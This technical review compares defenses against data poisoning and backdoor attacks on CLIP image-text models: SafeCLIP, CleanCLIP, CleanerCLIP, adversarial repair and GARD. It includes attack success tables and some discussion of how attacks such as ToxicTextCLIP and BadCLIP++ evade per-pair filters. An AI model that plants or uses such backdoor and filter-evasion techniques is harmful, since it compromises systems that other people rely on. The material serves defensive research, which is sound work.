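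A few of these zeros are weak evidence for the defense, such as the one for BadNet on Visual Genome, where the attack hardly worked even without it. The targeted results are stronger evidence when pooled, because each dataset had only 16 targets but no attack succeeded on any of the 64. If the attempts are independent, that is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%.

SafeCLIP also stopped targeted poisoning and BadNet when the image encoder was a vision transformer. On MSCOCO, it stopped attacks that combined BadNet, Blended and WaNet, whether the attacker put all three triggers on the same images or each on a separate group.

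For the models trained on three million pairs, average zero-shot accuracy over ten datasets was 0.9 points higher than plain CLIP's, and linear-probe accuracy was 0.5 points higher. Zero-shot accuracy rose on five of the datasets and fell on the other five. It rose from 48.2% to 54.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.9% to 22.6% on CIFAR-100, but fell from 19.4% to 18.2% on ImageNet and from 13.0% to 11.1% on Food-101.

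Surprisingly, accuracy held up even though nearly 40% of the pairs never entered the safe set. The augmentation and the unimodal losses probably made up for the missing pairs, since both can improve image vectors. Plain CLIP had neither, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of withholding pairs. Measuring that effect would require training CLIP on all the data with the same augmentation and unimodal losses.

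Longer training brings more pairs into the safe set. On one million pairs, extending SafeCLIP's training to 64 epochs raised its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 9.9% to 12.6%, and targeted poisoning and BadNet attacks still failed. Yang and colleagues report that the safe set held 80% of the data by then, although growing by 1% per epoch from 11.4% would have brought it to only about 70%.

Two papers from 2026 report far worse accuracy. *BadCLIP++* (2026) introduces a stronger backdoor and reports that SafeCLIP cut the attack's success rate to 0.37% but left clean accuracy at about 15–20%, too low for practical use. However, that accuracy would be normal if it was measured on ImageNet with a model trained from scratch on a few million pairs, since plain CLIP reached only 19.4% in that setting.

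In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested SafeCLIP against six attacks, mostly on 100,000 pairs, and clean performance fell by 25 to 77 points in five of the tests. Protection was erratic, with the success rate of BadCLIP++ falling by 64 points and that of a patch backdoor rising by 75. The patch and targeted results are multiples of 12.5 points, which suggests only eight test images, so the 75-point rise may come from six images. For accuracy to fall by 77 points, the undefended model must have started at 77% or higher. Training from scratch on 100,000 pairs would give far less than that on ImageNet, so either the test was much easier or the model was already pretrained. In a pretrained model, five epochs without any image-text loss could undo much of what it had learned about matching images to text. SafeCLIP's good accuracy therefore holds for the setting its designers tested,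 training from scratch on a larger dataset, and a defender should not assume it elsewhere.

### What it costs

Yang and colleagues put the added training time at about 30%. Their components add up to this figure for a run of 32 epochs after the warm-up:

| Component | Time, in plain CLIP epochs |
|---|---|
| Five unimodal epochs | 5 |
| Slow image-text pass | 1 |
| Fitting the mixture model once | 0.35 |
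| Updating the two sets, 32 times at 0.1 each | 3.2 |
| Total added | 9.55, or 29.8% of 32 |

The total would fall to 17% with one unimodal epoch instead of five. The updates take little computation because SafeCLIP recalculates similarities only for the top 30% of the previous ranking. Yang and colleagues found that this gave a safe set about as clean as a full recalculation did.

The estimate also assumes that a mixed epoch takes no longer than a plain one. Zhang and colleagues dispute this, having measured a SafeCLIP epoch at three times the length of a RoCLIP epoch. They point out that SafeCLIP processes an extra augmented copy of every risky example, and that about 75% of their data was risky. That would add roughly 75% to the work, which explains only part of the threefold gap. Timing a few hundred batches before a long run would show whether the assumption holds for a particular implementation.

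### What breaks the split

Yang and colleagues changed one part of SafeCLIP at a time, with targeted poisoning at 0.05%. In the first three rows below, the result is the share of all poisoned pairs that ended up in the first safe set.

| Change | Result measured | Normal SafeCLIP | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unimodal epoch instead of five | Poisoned pairs let in | 0.09% | 1% |
| No slow image-text pass | Poisoned pairs let in | 0.09% | 12.28% |
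| Two slow passes | Poisoned pairs let in | 0.09% | 6.8% |
| No neighbor pool | Attack success | 0% | 12.5–25% |
| No unimodal loss on the risky set | Attack success | 0% | 12.5% |
| Threshold of 0.5, one million pairs | Poison rate in the safe set | 0.000375% | 0.00625% |

Without the slow pass, the split was probably no better than chance, because the similarity between an image vector and a caption vector is meaningless if the encoders have never trained together. A random tenth of the data would contain about a tenth of the poison, and this safe set contained 12.28% of it.

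A second slow pass is harmful for the opposite reason, because the model begins to learn the false pairs. If there were 500 of them, 6.8% would be 34, and far fewer can be enough for targeted poisoning. But a single pass at ten times the low learning rate gave 0% attack success on all three datasets in that test, even though it should move the encoders further than two slow passes. Either repetition matters more than the size of the updates, or the later rankings and the augmentation can correct a fairly poor first split. Measuring attack success after two slow passes would help decide between these explanations, but the published test covers only the contents of the safe set.

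The neighbor pool and the unimodal loss on the risky set seem to matter later in training. Without that loss, the encoders learn nothing from the risky pairs, which make up most of the data, and probably become worse at sorting it.

The threshold leaves little room for adjustment. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 enlarged the first safe set from 11.4% to 45.2% of the one million pairs but raised its poison rate about 17-fold. The same change raised the poison rate on MSCOCO more than eightfold. Raising the threshold to 0.95 kept out all the poison but left only 5.8% of the one million pairs, 0.7% of MSCOCO and none of Visual Genome. A defender with a new dataset should check the size of the first safe set before continuing, because a threshold that works on one dataset can select no pairs from another.

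In a normal run, the safe set also grows to 45% of the data, but this takes more than 30 epochs. By then the encoders have had much more training on well-matched pairs and should rank the remaining pairs more reliably.

### Heavier poisoning

SafeCLIP still blocked most attacks at somewhat higher poison rates. When 0.1% of one million pairs were poisoned (1,000 pairs), one of 16 targeted attacks succeeded and BadNet failed. On MSCOCO, BadNet failed even at 0.5% (400 pairs). But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that at rates as high as 0.5%, they could not separate most of the poisoned pairs after the warm-up. Enough poisoned pairs can reinforce each other as true pairs do, so even the slow pass can link their images to their captions. Yang and colleagues suggest using a small set of clean pairs to handle higher rates, but did not test this.

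Newer comparisons often use this rate. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), which compares a new detection method with SafeCLIP and others, uses 0.5%, or 15,000 of three million pairs. It attributes the setting to Bansal and colleagues, but their main experiments used a tenth of that rate.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues on one million pairs, SafeCLIP kept the success rate of every backdoor at or below 5.5% at a poison rate of 0.5%, which is better than the warning in its paper suggests. Their result for Blended on MSCOCO was much worse, but the poison rate there was 5% (4,000 pairs), more than 30 times the rate in the original test. An imperfect split can evidently still weaken an attack a great deal, perhaps because the poisoned pairs that get into the safe set are augmented and the others stay out for much of the run.

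Zhang and colleagues also object that at a 0.5% poisoning rate, SafeCLIP marks more than 70% of the clean data as risky, which harms the model. This is true, but heavy poisoning is not the main cause, since the first safe set already leaves out 82% to 93% of the data at a 0.05% rate, depending on the dataset. SafeCLIP excludes this data at the start by design and brings some of it back as the safe set grows. The objection therefore matters most for short runs, which end before many clean pairs have returned.

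### Attackers who know about the defense

Yang and colleagues considered two attacks aimed at SafeCLIP. The first targets the unimodal losses. The attacker adds a trigger to images of one class and keeps their true captions, so that the image encoder learns to associate the trigger with the class even if the pairs stay in the risky set. With up to 1,500 of these images among one million training pairs (0.15%), the attack had a 0% success rate in a linear probe.

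After the warm-up, 94.5% of the triggered images were in the risky set, but this is weak evidence of detection because about 89% of all pairs are there at this stage in a normal run. The triggered images had true captions, which made these pairs hard to distinguish, and about 80 of the 1,500 entered the safe set immediately. Exclusion alone therefore can't explain why the attack failed. The neighbor pool and the augmentation may have stopped it, or the attack may be too weak at this poison rate to work on any model. The paper does not report the attack's success rate without SafeCLIP, which would show which explanation is right.

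The second attack comes from semi-supervised learning, where a model learns from a few labeled images and many unlabeled ones. The attacker adds a series of images that blend gradually from one class into the target image, and the wrong label spreads along the series. Yang and colleagues argue, without testing it, that this attack cannot work here. They reason that every image needs a caption, so the images close to the target amount to a weak form of targeted poisoning, which SafeCLIP already stops, and the images at the other end are harmless.

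This argument is not fully convincing, because it treats each pair separately and the attack depends on their order. SafeCLIP adds the next-best-matching pairs after every epoch, and the pairs it has just trained on influence which ones it adds next. A gradual series of poisoned pairs might exploit this. It might also fail, since the poisoned pairs have to compete with a large amount of clean data for each place in the safe set. Only an experiment could show whether the attack would work.

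### False captions that fit the image

The most direct way to get past SafeCLIP is to make a false pair look well matched, but neither of the two attacks above uses this approach. *ToxicTextCLIP* comes close, because it tailors its captions to the false class. Against SafeCLIP, it still succeeded on about 15 of 24 targets (64%) on one million Conceptual Captions pairs, compared with 23 without a defense. On one million YFCC pairs, it succeeded on 13 (54%), compared with 22. An older attack with ordinary false captions succeeded on six and four targets, respectively.

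These runs lasted only ten epochs, so they don't show how SafeCLIP performs in a full run. But the short training is unlikely to have helped the attack, because the model had fewer chances to learn the false pairs and the safe set had less time to grow.

A better measure of similarity might have caught most of these captions. Li and colleagues scored pairs from the same attack with OpenAI's fully trained CLIP model and flagged 94% of the poisoned pairs and 4% of the clean ones. SafeCLIP makes its first split with encoders that have trained together for only one pass at a low learning rate. A defender who already has a trustworthy CLIP model could use it for that split instead, although nobody appears to have tested this combination. Filtering would not be enough by itself, since removing the flagged pairs reduced the attack's success rate by only 46 percentage points, and the few poisoned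 pairs that remained still did considerable damage.

Even a good model can't flag a poisoned pair whose caption fits the image. The same filter found only 26% of the poisoned pairs in BadCLIP++, and 1% in an attack that manipulates visual concepts. Li and colleagues explain that such filters check each pair separately, while an attack works through the combined effect of many pairs, each of which can look normal. Their own filter also compares pairs with each other, for example by checking whether images with similar captions look alike and whether an uncommon phrase keeps recurring among suspicious pairs. It found all of the BadCLIP++ pairs and 99.6% of those in the concept attack, but also flagged 4–5% of the clean data. It missed the BadCLIP++ pairs when they made up less than 5% of the dataset, and most attackers would need far less than that.

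## Repairing a poisoned model by augmented fine-tuning

CleanCLIP, the method of Bansal and colleagues, fine-tunes the poisoned model on clean pairs after pretraining. It uses the combined loss, which failed to stop three of four backdoors when applied during pretraining. On models trained on three million pairs, CleanCLIP cut the success rate of all four backdoors to about 11% or less and lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. In later tests, the result depended heavily on the trigger and on the amount of clean data.

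### The procedure

The defender does not need to know the poisoned data, the trigger or the attacker's label. The steps are as follows:

1. Collect about 100,000 clean pairs. Bansal and colleagues took theirs from the pretraining dataset, of which they made up 3.3%.
2. Make an altered copy of each image with AutoAugment and of each caption with EDA.
3. Compute the combined loss on batches of 64 pairs, with both weights at 1.
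4. Train both encoders for 10 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, a fiftieth of the rate in pretraining.

This repair processes a million pairs, compared with 192 million in pretraining. Even if the altered copies double the work, the repair takes about 1% of the original computation.

### What the repair changes in the model

In a test with the Blended trigger, CleanCLIP reduced the average distance between an image and its triggered copy from 1.62 to 0.57, compared with 0.4 in a clean model. This removed about 86% of the excess over the clean model, and the triggered images no longer formed a separate cluster.

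Fine-tuning weakens the backdoor even though the clean pairs contain no triggers and the unimodal loss never compares a triggered image with its original. Bansal and colleagues explain that learning about images and texts separately weakens the false link between the trigger and the label. Matching a dog photo to its altered copy reinforces features that survive the alteration, such as the dog's shape. The encoder's response to the trigger is not reinforced, so it probably fades as the weights change. The same loss cannot weaken this response during pretraining on poisoned data, because every pass through the poisoned pairs restores it.

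One distance reported in the paper's appendix is hard to reconcile with the other results. The attacker's label was "banana", and the distance between triggered images and ordinary banana photos fell from 1.5 to 0.5 after the repair. Taken literally, this means the triggered images ended up closer to banana photos than to their own originals, although the repaired model classified only about one in ten of them as a banana. The reported value may be the distance between the centers of the two groups, which would be much smaller than the typical distance between individual images.

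A linear probe gives clearer evidence that the image encoder itself improved. Against the BadNet attack, CleanCLIP reduced the probe's attack success rate from 90% to 3.7% and left its clean accuracy at 40%.

### Why the repair needs both losses

Bansal and colleagues also fine-tuned the poisoned models with each loss separately. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by zero-shot clean accuracy on ImageNet.

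| Trigger | Before repair | Image-text loss alone | Unimodal loss alone | Both (CleanCLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.9% / 19.1% | 99.8% / 18.5% | 0.9% / 13.1% | 10.5% / 18.1% |
| Blended | 99.5% / 18.3% | 99.0% / 17.8% | 0.5% / 11.1% | 9.8% / 18.1% |
| WaNet | 99.2% / 18.8% | 98.0% / 17.9% | 0.02% / 12.8% | 0.1% / 18.7% |
| Label-consistent | 83.6% / 19.3% | 70.1% / 18.4% | 0.9% / 13.4% | 11.1% / 19.0% |

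The image-text loss alone hardly affects the backdoors. The model has already trained on these clean pairs 64 times, so it matches most of them about as well as it can, and the loss gives it little reason to change. It can keep its response to the trigger at no cost, because no clean image contains one. The unimodal loss is new to the model and forces larger changes. (This advantage may shrink if pretraining already included a unimodal loss.)

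Fine-tuning with the unimodal loss alone removes the backdoors but also reduces accuracy by about a third. As the two encoders change, nothing keeps dog photos close to captions about dogs, so the model gradually loses the true matches along with the false one. Adding the image-text loss preserves the true matches without reinforcing the false one.

The combination does not remove the backdoor completely. BadNet still succeeds 10.5% of the time, compared with the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. An attacker who can try several images will probably find one that works.

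Bansal and colleagues did not test CleanCLIP on targeted poisoning. Fine-tuning on clean pairs with similar subjects might correct the target's vector, but a targeted attack has no trigger for the model to forget, so the backdoor results do not show whether CleanCLIP would work against it.

### Choosing the weight and the clean data

Increasing the weight of the unimodal loss makes the repair stronger. Bansal and colleagues raised this weight from 0.5 to 8 while keeping the image-text loss at a weight of 1. The success rate of the Blended attack fell at every step, and clean accuracy hardly changed, so a relatively small share of image-text loss seems enough to preserve the true matches. For BadNet, a weight of 8 gave a success rate of 7.7%, compared with 10.5% for the default. A defender could reasonably start at 8 and reduce the weight if accuracy falls.

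The amount of clean data matters more for some triggers than for others:

| Trigger | 10,000 clean pairs | 50,000 clean pairs | 100,000 clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 53.0% | 50.3% | 10.5% |
| Blended | 5.9% | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| WaNet | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Label-consistent | 27.5% | 20.3% | 11.1% |

The two patch triggers are harder to remove than the overlay and the warping, although people can see a patch more easily. This may be because AutoAugment's color changes and distortions affect the whole image, as Blended and WaNet do, and do not resemble a pasted patch. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) found that CleanCLIP also fails against overlays with a clear structure, such as text.

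Because the number of epochs was fixed, the model trained on 10,000 pairs also received a tenth as many updates as the one trained on 100,000, so longer training might make up for some of the missing data. The results also vary between runs. The Blended attack has a success rate of 7.2% here and 9.8% in the main results, apparently with the same settings, and BadNet's sudden drop between 50,000 and 100,000 pairs may be partly due to chance.

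A later test also suggests that CleanCLIP needs a lot of clean data. In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) poisoned a version of OpenAI's CLIP that uses a vision transformer as its image encoder. After CleanCLIP with 500,000 Conceptual Captions pairs, the BadNet attack still succeeded 31% of the time. With 20,000 ImageNet images, it succeeded 99.8% of the time, so the repair had no effect. The source of the data changed along with the amount, but ImageNet is clean and varied, so the amount is the more likely cause of the difference.

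Fine-tuning on clean pairs from a different source can work, but it lowers accuracy. Bansal and colleagues repaired their models with 100,000 pairs from MSCOCO or SBU Captions, a collection of captioned photos. The four backdoors then succeeded 9.8% of the time on average with MSCOCO and 6.9% with SBU Captions, but accuracy fell from 18.9% to 15.1% with both. They attribute the loss to the difference between the datasets, but their learning rate of 0.0005, 50 times the default, could have caused much of it. Results for individual triggers varied widely, with no clear pattern. BadNet's success rate was 29% with MSCOCO and 2.5% with SBU Captions, while Blended's was 0% and 20%.

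Choosing the clean pairs more carefully has not clearly helped. Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, compared a poisoned model's labels with the objects that a separate segmentation model found in the image. If the poisoned model labeled an image "umbrella" but the segmentation model found no umbrella, they suspected a trigger. They then applied CleanCLIP's method to 100,000 clean pairs, with extra pairs for the labels the backdoor affected. BadNet's success rate was 9.7%, compared with 10.6% for CleanCLIP, and accuracy was 19.4%, compared with 18.1%.

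This small gain is uncertain because the CleanCLIP figures appear to come from the 2023 paper, which used a different target label. The WaNet attack still succeeded 12.3% of the time after the new method, far above the 0.1% that Bansal and colleagues reported for CleanCLIP. The search for suspicious labels also requires images that contain the trigger, and a defender with only a downloaded model and clean pairs has no such images.

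Heavier poisoning makes the repair less effective, even when the attack looks equally strong beforehand. The following results are all for BadNet:

| Poisoned pairs | Pretraining pairs | Poison rate | Success before repair | Success after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3 million | 0.0025% | 95.3% | 2.4% |
| 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | 98.1% | 3.7% |
| 1,500 | 3 million | 0.05% | 99.9% | 7.7% |
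| 1,500 | 1.5 million | 0.1% | 98.9% | 10.9% |
| 1,500 | 0.5 million | 0.3% | 99.7% | 24.7% |

The first three repairs used a weight of 8 for the unimodal loss. The paper is inconsistent about the weight for the last two, but Bansal and colleagues report that raising it from 1 to 8 reduced the 24.7% to 14%. The two smaller datasets also produced weaker models, so the poison rate may not explain the whole difference. The attack success rate before the repair is a poor predictor of how much of the backdoor will remain.

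### Fine-tuning on labeled images instead

If the defender only needs a classifier for a fixed set of classes, ordinary supervised fine-tuning removes these backdoors more thoroughly. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder on 50,000 labeled ImageNet images, 50 per class, for 10 epochs. The attack success rate was then 0% for three of the four backdoors and 0.17% for the label-consistent one. With only 5,000 images, five per class, it was 0% for all four.

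Clean accuracy was about 41% with 50,000 images, 22% with 10,000 and 13% with 5,000. The 41% is not comparable with CleanCLIP's 18%, because the classifier trained on labeled examples of the test classes, while zero-shot classification uses only descriptions of those classes. A fairer comparison is with the linear probe on the encoder repaired with CleanCLIP, which had almost the same accuracy (40%) but a BadNet success rate of 3.7%.

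With supervised fine-tuning, CLIP loses its unusual ability to classify images by any text description. The new classifier can assign only the classes in its training data, and because only the image encoder is trained, its vectors may no longer match the text encoder's. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the backdoor disappears because the image encoder loses much of what it learned in pretraining, which would also damage other uses of the model.

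After supervised fine-tuning, the Blended trigger still moved an image's vector by an average of 0.71, compared with 0.57 after CleanCLIP, yet the attack never succeeded. A trigger can evidently move an image's vector without moving it towards the attacker's label. The distance helps explain how a repair works, but the attack success rate is still needed to measure safety.

### Counterfactual captions

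CleanCLIP alters both images and captions, but Bansal and colleagues did not test how much each contributes. In *Adversarial Backdoor Defense in CLIP* (2024), Kuang, Liang and colleagues provide some evidence that EDA does little on its own. They fine-tuned poisoned models on 250,000 clean pairs with the image-text loss. Using EDA on the captions reduced BadNet's success rate from 66% to 60% and changed the rates for two other backdoors by less than two percentage points. CleanCLIP uses EDA somewhat differently, putting the altered captions in a separate text-only loss.

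Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *TA-Cleaner*, offer an explanation. Synonyms have similar vectors in CLIP, so a caption that EDA has altered stays close to the original. Their method, which they later renamed CleanerCLIP, adds captions that differ in meaning. In each epoch, it randomly selects K pairs and makes two short texts from each caption:

1. A parser finds the subject, the verb that relates it to an object, and the object. These form the positive text, with or without their adjectives. "A brown dog chasing a small cat across the yard" might become "brown dog chasing cat". If the caption has no such structure, only its main word remains.
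2. The method then replaces the adjectives, the verb or the nouns to make a negative text, such as "brown dog painting cat". The replacements come from the WordNet dictionary and from lists of 3,000 words of each type, which Xun and colleagues generated with ChatGPT.

The negative text is counterfactual because it describes something that the image does not show. If $P_i$ and $N_i$ are the vectors of the positive and negative texts for image $I_i$, the image's side of the added loss is

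$$L_{\text{sub}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_i,P_i\rangle/t_p}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\langle I_i,P_j\rangle/t_p}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\langle I_i,N_k\rangle/t_n}}$$

The indices in the paper are inconsistent, and this is the most natural reading. The loss pulls each image towards its positive text and pushes it away from the other positive texts and all the negative ones. CleanerCLIP averages it with a similar loss for the texts and adds the result, with an adjustable weight, to CleanCLIP's combined loss. Both temperatures, $t_p$ and $t_n$, are 0.3. The defense worked less well when $t_p$ was higher than $t_n$, which gives the negative texts less influence.

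The negative texts rarely contain the attacker's label. Even if the method replaced two nouns in each of 3,000 captions with words from a list of 3,000, the label "banana" would appear only about twice per epoch. The added loss therefore can't work mainly by pushing images away from it. More likely, the loss makes the encoders more sensitive to small differences in meaning, which changes the text vectors that the trigger depends on.

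Xun and colleagues tested the method on OpenAI's CLIP. They poisoned the model by fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 (0.3%) were poisoned, then repaired it with 500,000 clean pairs. They used three familiar triggers along with SIG (a faint signal across the image), SSBA (an invisible trigger that differs from image to image), and BadCLIP (a patch optimized to bring triggered images close to the target label's vectors). The table also gives top-10 success, the share of triggered images for which the attacker's label is among the model's ten best guesses.

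| Trigger | Before repair | Image-text loss alone | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | CleanCLIP, top 10 | CleanerCLIP, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 91.3% | 62.1% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 17.1% | 6.8% |
| Blended | 68.7% | 40.5% | 13.3% | 12.8% | 48.0% | 46.7% |
| SIG | 80.1% | 7.7% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 44.9% | 15.7% |
| WaNet | 91.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| SSBA | 50.1% | 3.8% | 3.9% | 1.1% | 33.3% | 10.3% |
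| BadCLIP | 99.3% | 96.2% | 69.9% | 17.9% | 92.0% | 28.1% |

CleanerCLIP helped most against BadCLIP, the strongest attack, and made almost no difference against Blended. Clean accuracy fell from about 59% to between 51% and 55% with either method. Traces of the backdoors remained after the repair. The Blended trigger still brought "banana" into the top ten for nearly half of the images, compared with 1% for random guessing.

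These backdoors were easier to remove than those of Bansal and colleagues. Fine-tuning with the image-text loss alone reduced WaNet's success rate to 0.6%, but left it at 98% in the earlier tests. Xun and colleagues planted their backdoors with only five epochs of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.000001, then repaired the model for ten epochs at 4.5 times that rate. In the earlier tests, the model had learned the backdoor over 64 epochs of pretraining. The table is therefore good evidence about repairing a model that someone tampered with after pretraining, but weaker evidence about repairing one pretrained on poisoned data.

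CleanerCLIP also had an advantage in the tests that a real defender would lack. It used 1,000 selected pairs per epoch against five of the attacks, but 3,000 against BadCLIP because that attack was known to be strong. A defender who does not know the attack should use 3,000. Increasing the number of pairs from 50 to 3,000 lowered clean accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

### Searching for the most harmful alteration

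Random color changes and tilts rarely resemble a trigger, so Kuang and colleagues replaced these image augmentations with adversarial perturbations, which are faint patterns optimized to mislead the model. A poisoned model can give the perturbed images vectors similar to those of triggered images. Fine-tuning on the perturbed images with their captions trains the model to ignore the pattern and, ideally, the trigger as well.

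Fine-tuning on perturbed images, with EDA applied to the captions, reduced BadNet's success rate to 5.4% and BadCLIP's to 36.0%, compared with 14.0% and 89.6% for CleanCLIP. Clean accuracy was about 53%, one or two percentage points below CleanCLIP's. EDA had little effect by itself, but combining it with the image perturbations lowered the success rates by another 5 to 10 points.

The search for the pattern compares the poisoned encoder with a clean one, but a defender who already has a clean model of the same kind could use that model instead. With neither the clean encoder nor EDA, BadNet's success rate was 18.4% and Blended's was 30.5%, both higher than with CleanCLIP. The comparison with CleanCLIP may also be uneven. Against BadCLIP, CleanCLIP left a higher attack success rate than fine-tuning on the image-text loss alone (89.6% against 74.9%) but preserved slightly more accuracy, so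 it may have run with gentler settings.

GARD, the method of Wang and colleagues, needs no clean model. For each clean image, it searches for two alterations that move the image's vector as far as possible. One is a faint change to the whole image, of at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel, and the other is a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. The search repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that moves the vector most, while keeping within these limits. If $\hat I_j$ is the vector of the altered image, the repair then minimizes

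$$L_{\text{realign}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(1-\langle \hat I_j,I_j\rangle\right)$$

for each type of alteration, together with the image-text loss on the clean pairs. It holds the original vector $I_j$ fixed, so only the altered image moves. Unlike CleanCLIP's unimodal loss, this one does not push different images apart.

The search can find a backdoor without knowing the trigger because a poisoned encoder is unusually sensitive to changes that resemble the trigger. In one test, the real trigger was a 16-pixel BadCLIP patch in the bottom right corner, and the search optimized a 32-pixel patch in the center. The attacker's label still gained the most probability on average of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

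GARD reduced the success rates of six attacks to below 1% on each of two versions of OpenAI's CLIP, using only 20,000 ImageNet images. Both the patch and the faint change were necessary. Without the patch, BadCLIP still had a success rate of 99.8%, and without the faint change, a backdoor with an optimized whole-image trigger still had one of 37%. A backdoor whose trigger resembles neither alteration might therefore survive. Wang and colleagues also tested GARD on four backdoors designed to withstand it, and it reduced the success rate of each to below 1%.

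GARD also depends on having enough clean data. The whole-image backdoor succeeded 16% of the time with 10,000 images instead of 20,000, and 88% of the time with 1,000.

The accuracy results probably overstate how well the method preserves the model's abilities. With the vision transformer, accuracy stayed within about 2.5 points of the poisoned model's, but both the repair and the test used ImageNet. Fine-tuning on those images with the image-text loss alone raised the accuracy of the model poisoned with BadCLIP from 60.6% to 62.7%, so training on the test classes may hide a loss of other abilities. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, repairing the model poisoned with BadNet lowered accuracy from 58.9% to 53.4%, only slightly better than CleanCLIP's 52.7%.

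CleanCLIP's results differ greatly between these papers. On ResNet-50 models first trained on about 400 million pairs, BadNet's success rate after CleanCLIP was 1.9% in the tests of Xun and colleagues, 14.0% in those of Kuang and colleagues, and 22.0% in those of Wang and colleagues. Xun and Wang's groups both used 500,000 clean pairs and ended with almost the same accuracy, so the amount of clean data does not explain the gap. Differences in how each group planted the backdoor and set the learning rate probably matter, so a defender choosing between repair methods should compare them on the same poisoned model.

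## When the pretraining loss makes repair harder

Most of these repairs started from models pretrained with the image-text loss alone, which had not yet been trained with a unimodal loss like CleanCLIP's. Recipes such as SLIP and DeCLIP include unimodal losses in pretraining to raise accuracy. Verma and colleagues tested CleanCLIP on models pretrained with unimodal losses, in work first released in 2023 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. CleanCLIP could still remove the backdoor, but the models lost 16% to 45% of their accuracy, considerably more than matching models pretrained without those losses.

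### The experiment

Verma and colleagues pretrained two models on each poisoned dataset, one with the image-text loss alone and one with the combined loss. For the BadNet attack, they poisoned 0.05% of the pairs, which was 1,500 in the three-million-pair dataset and 3,000 in the six-million-pair dataset. The trigger was a 16-pixel patch of random noise at a random position, and the false captions named a banana. The image encoder was a ResNet-50, except in one test with a vision transformer. They also planted a label-consistent backdoor with 3,000 pairs in six million, and planted BadNet in OpenAI's pretrained CLIP by training it further on the six million pairs.

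The combined loss gave higher accuracy, so comparing the final models would have been unfair. Verma and colleagues instead compared the most accurate checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) from the image-text run with the checkpoint from the combined run closest to it in accuracy.

They then ran CleanCLIP for 20 epochs on 100,000 clean pairs, trying 12 to 85 learning rates per model in the main searches. After every epoch, they measured ImageNet accuracy and attack success rate. A model counted as clean if the backdoor worked on at most 5% of the test images. The table shows the most accurate clean model from each search. Values marked "about" are calculated from the reported relative change.

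| Backdoor and data | Pretraining loss | Attack success before repair | Accuracy before | Best accuracy when clean | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, 3 million pairs | Image-text | 99.9% | 16.0% | 16.5% | +3% |
| | Combined | 99.0% | 17.0% | 14.2% | −17% |
| BadNet, 6 million pairs | Image-text | 99.98% | 23.8% | 24.0% | +1% |
| | Combined | 99.5% | 23.9% | 13.1% | −45% |
| Label-consistent, 6 million pairs | Image-text | 88.3% | 23.0% | about 25% | +10% |
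| | Combined | 88.0% | 23.1% | about 19% | −16% |
| BadNet, OpenAI's CLIP trained further | Image-text | 99.2% | 60.3% | about 50% | −17% |
| | Combined | 90.2% | 59.8% | about 40% | −33% |

With the vision transformer, the relative loss was 30% after pretraining with the image-text loss and 41% after the combined loss.

With the combined loss, the repair lowered accuracy more in all five comparisons, but the 45% is not typical. In that case, the combined model kept 46% less of its accuracy than its counterpart did, compared with 16% to 24% less in the other four. Each comparison appears to rest on one pair of models, so another training run could give somewhat different figures.

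Other factors besides the pretraining loss also affect how hard repair is. CleanCLIP substantially reduced the accuracy of the vision transformer and OpenAI's CLIP even when the poisoned training used no unimodal losses, and these models are closer to the ones people use than a ResNet-50 with 24% accuracy.

### What could explain the difference

Higher starting accuracy can't be the cause, because the paired models' accuracies differed by at most about one percentage point where both figures are available. The backdoor also didn't look stronger before the repair, since the combined models had slightly lower attack success rates, and the rate in OpenAI's CLIP was nine points lower.

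The matched models also differ in batch size, with 256 pairs for the image-text models and 128 for the combined models. Smaller batches give each poisoned pair more weight in an update, which might make the backdoor harder to remove. This is less likely to be the main cause, because Bansal and colleagues also used batches of 128, with the image-text loss alone, and CleanCLIP reduced BadNet's success rate to 10.5% while accuracy fell by only one point. But the comparison is not exact, since 10.5% would not have counted as clean here.

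Another possible cause is that pretraining has already reduced the repair loss. This loss pulls an image and its altered copy together with strength (1 − p)/τ, where p is the probability of picking the right copy. Suppose p is 0.60 in a model never trained on this loss and 0.99 in one trained on it for 64 epochs (both values of p are invented). The pull is then 40 times weaker in the second model, so repair changes its encoder little.

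Verma and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a third loss to CleanCLIP that the model had not trained on. This loss trains the image encoder to predict which of 1,000 groups an image belongs to. The groups came either from clustering the encoder's own vectors or from the labels of SigLIP, a much stronger image-text model with 83% accuracy on ImageNet. Neither version removed the backdoor without a large drop in accuracy. They conclude that reusing a loss from pretraining does not fully explain why the repair fails, and that pretraining with the combined loss makes the model learn the backdoor more strongly.

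The test is reasonable because CleanCLIP also works on ordinary models by adding an unfamiliar loss to a familiar one. But the clustering loss may be a weaker repair, because it acts only on the image encoder, while CleanCLIP's unimodal loss changes both encoders. A better test would pretrain a model with the image-text and clustering losses and then repair it with CleanCLIP. If the repair worked, familiarity would be the more likely cause.

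The combined loss could plausibly strengthen a backdoor. The unimodal loss can reward the encoder for detecting a patch, so both losses would support its response to the trigger. This explanation fits the results for patches, but Verma and colleagues did not measure how strongly the encoders responded to the trigger, and did not test a whole-image trigger such as Blended.

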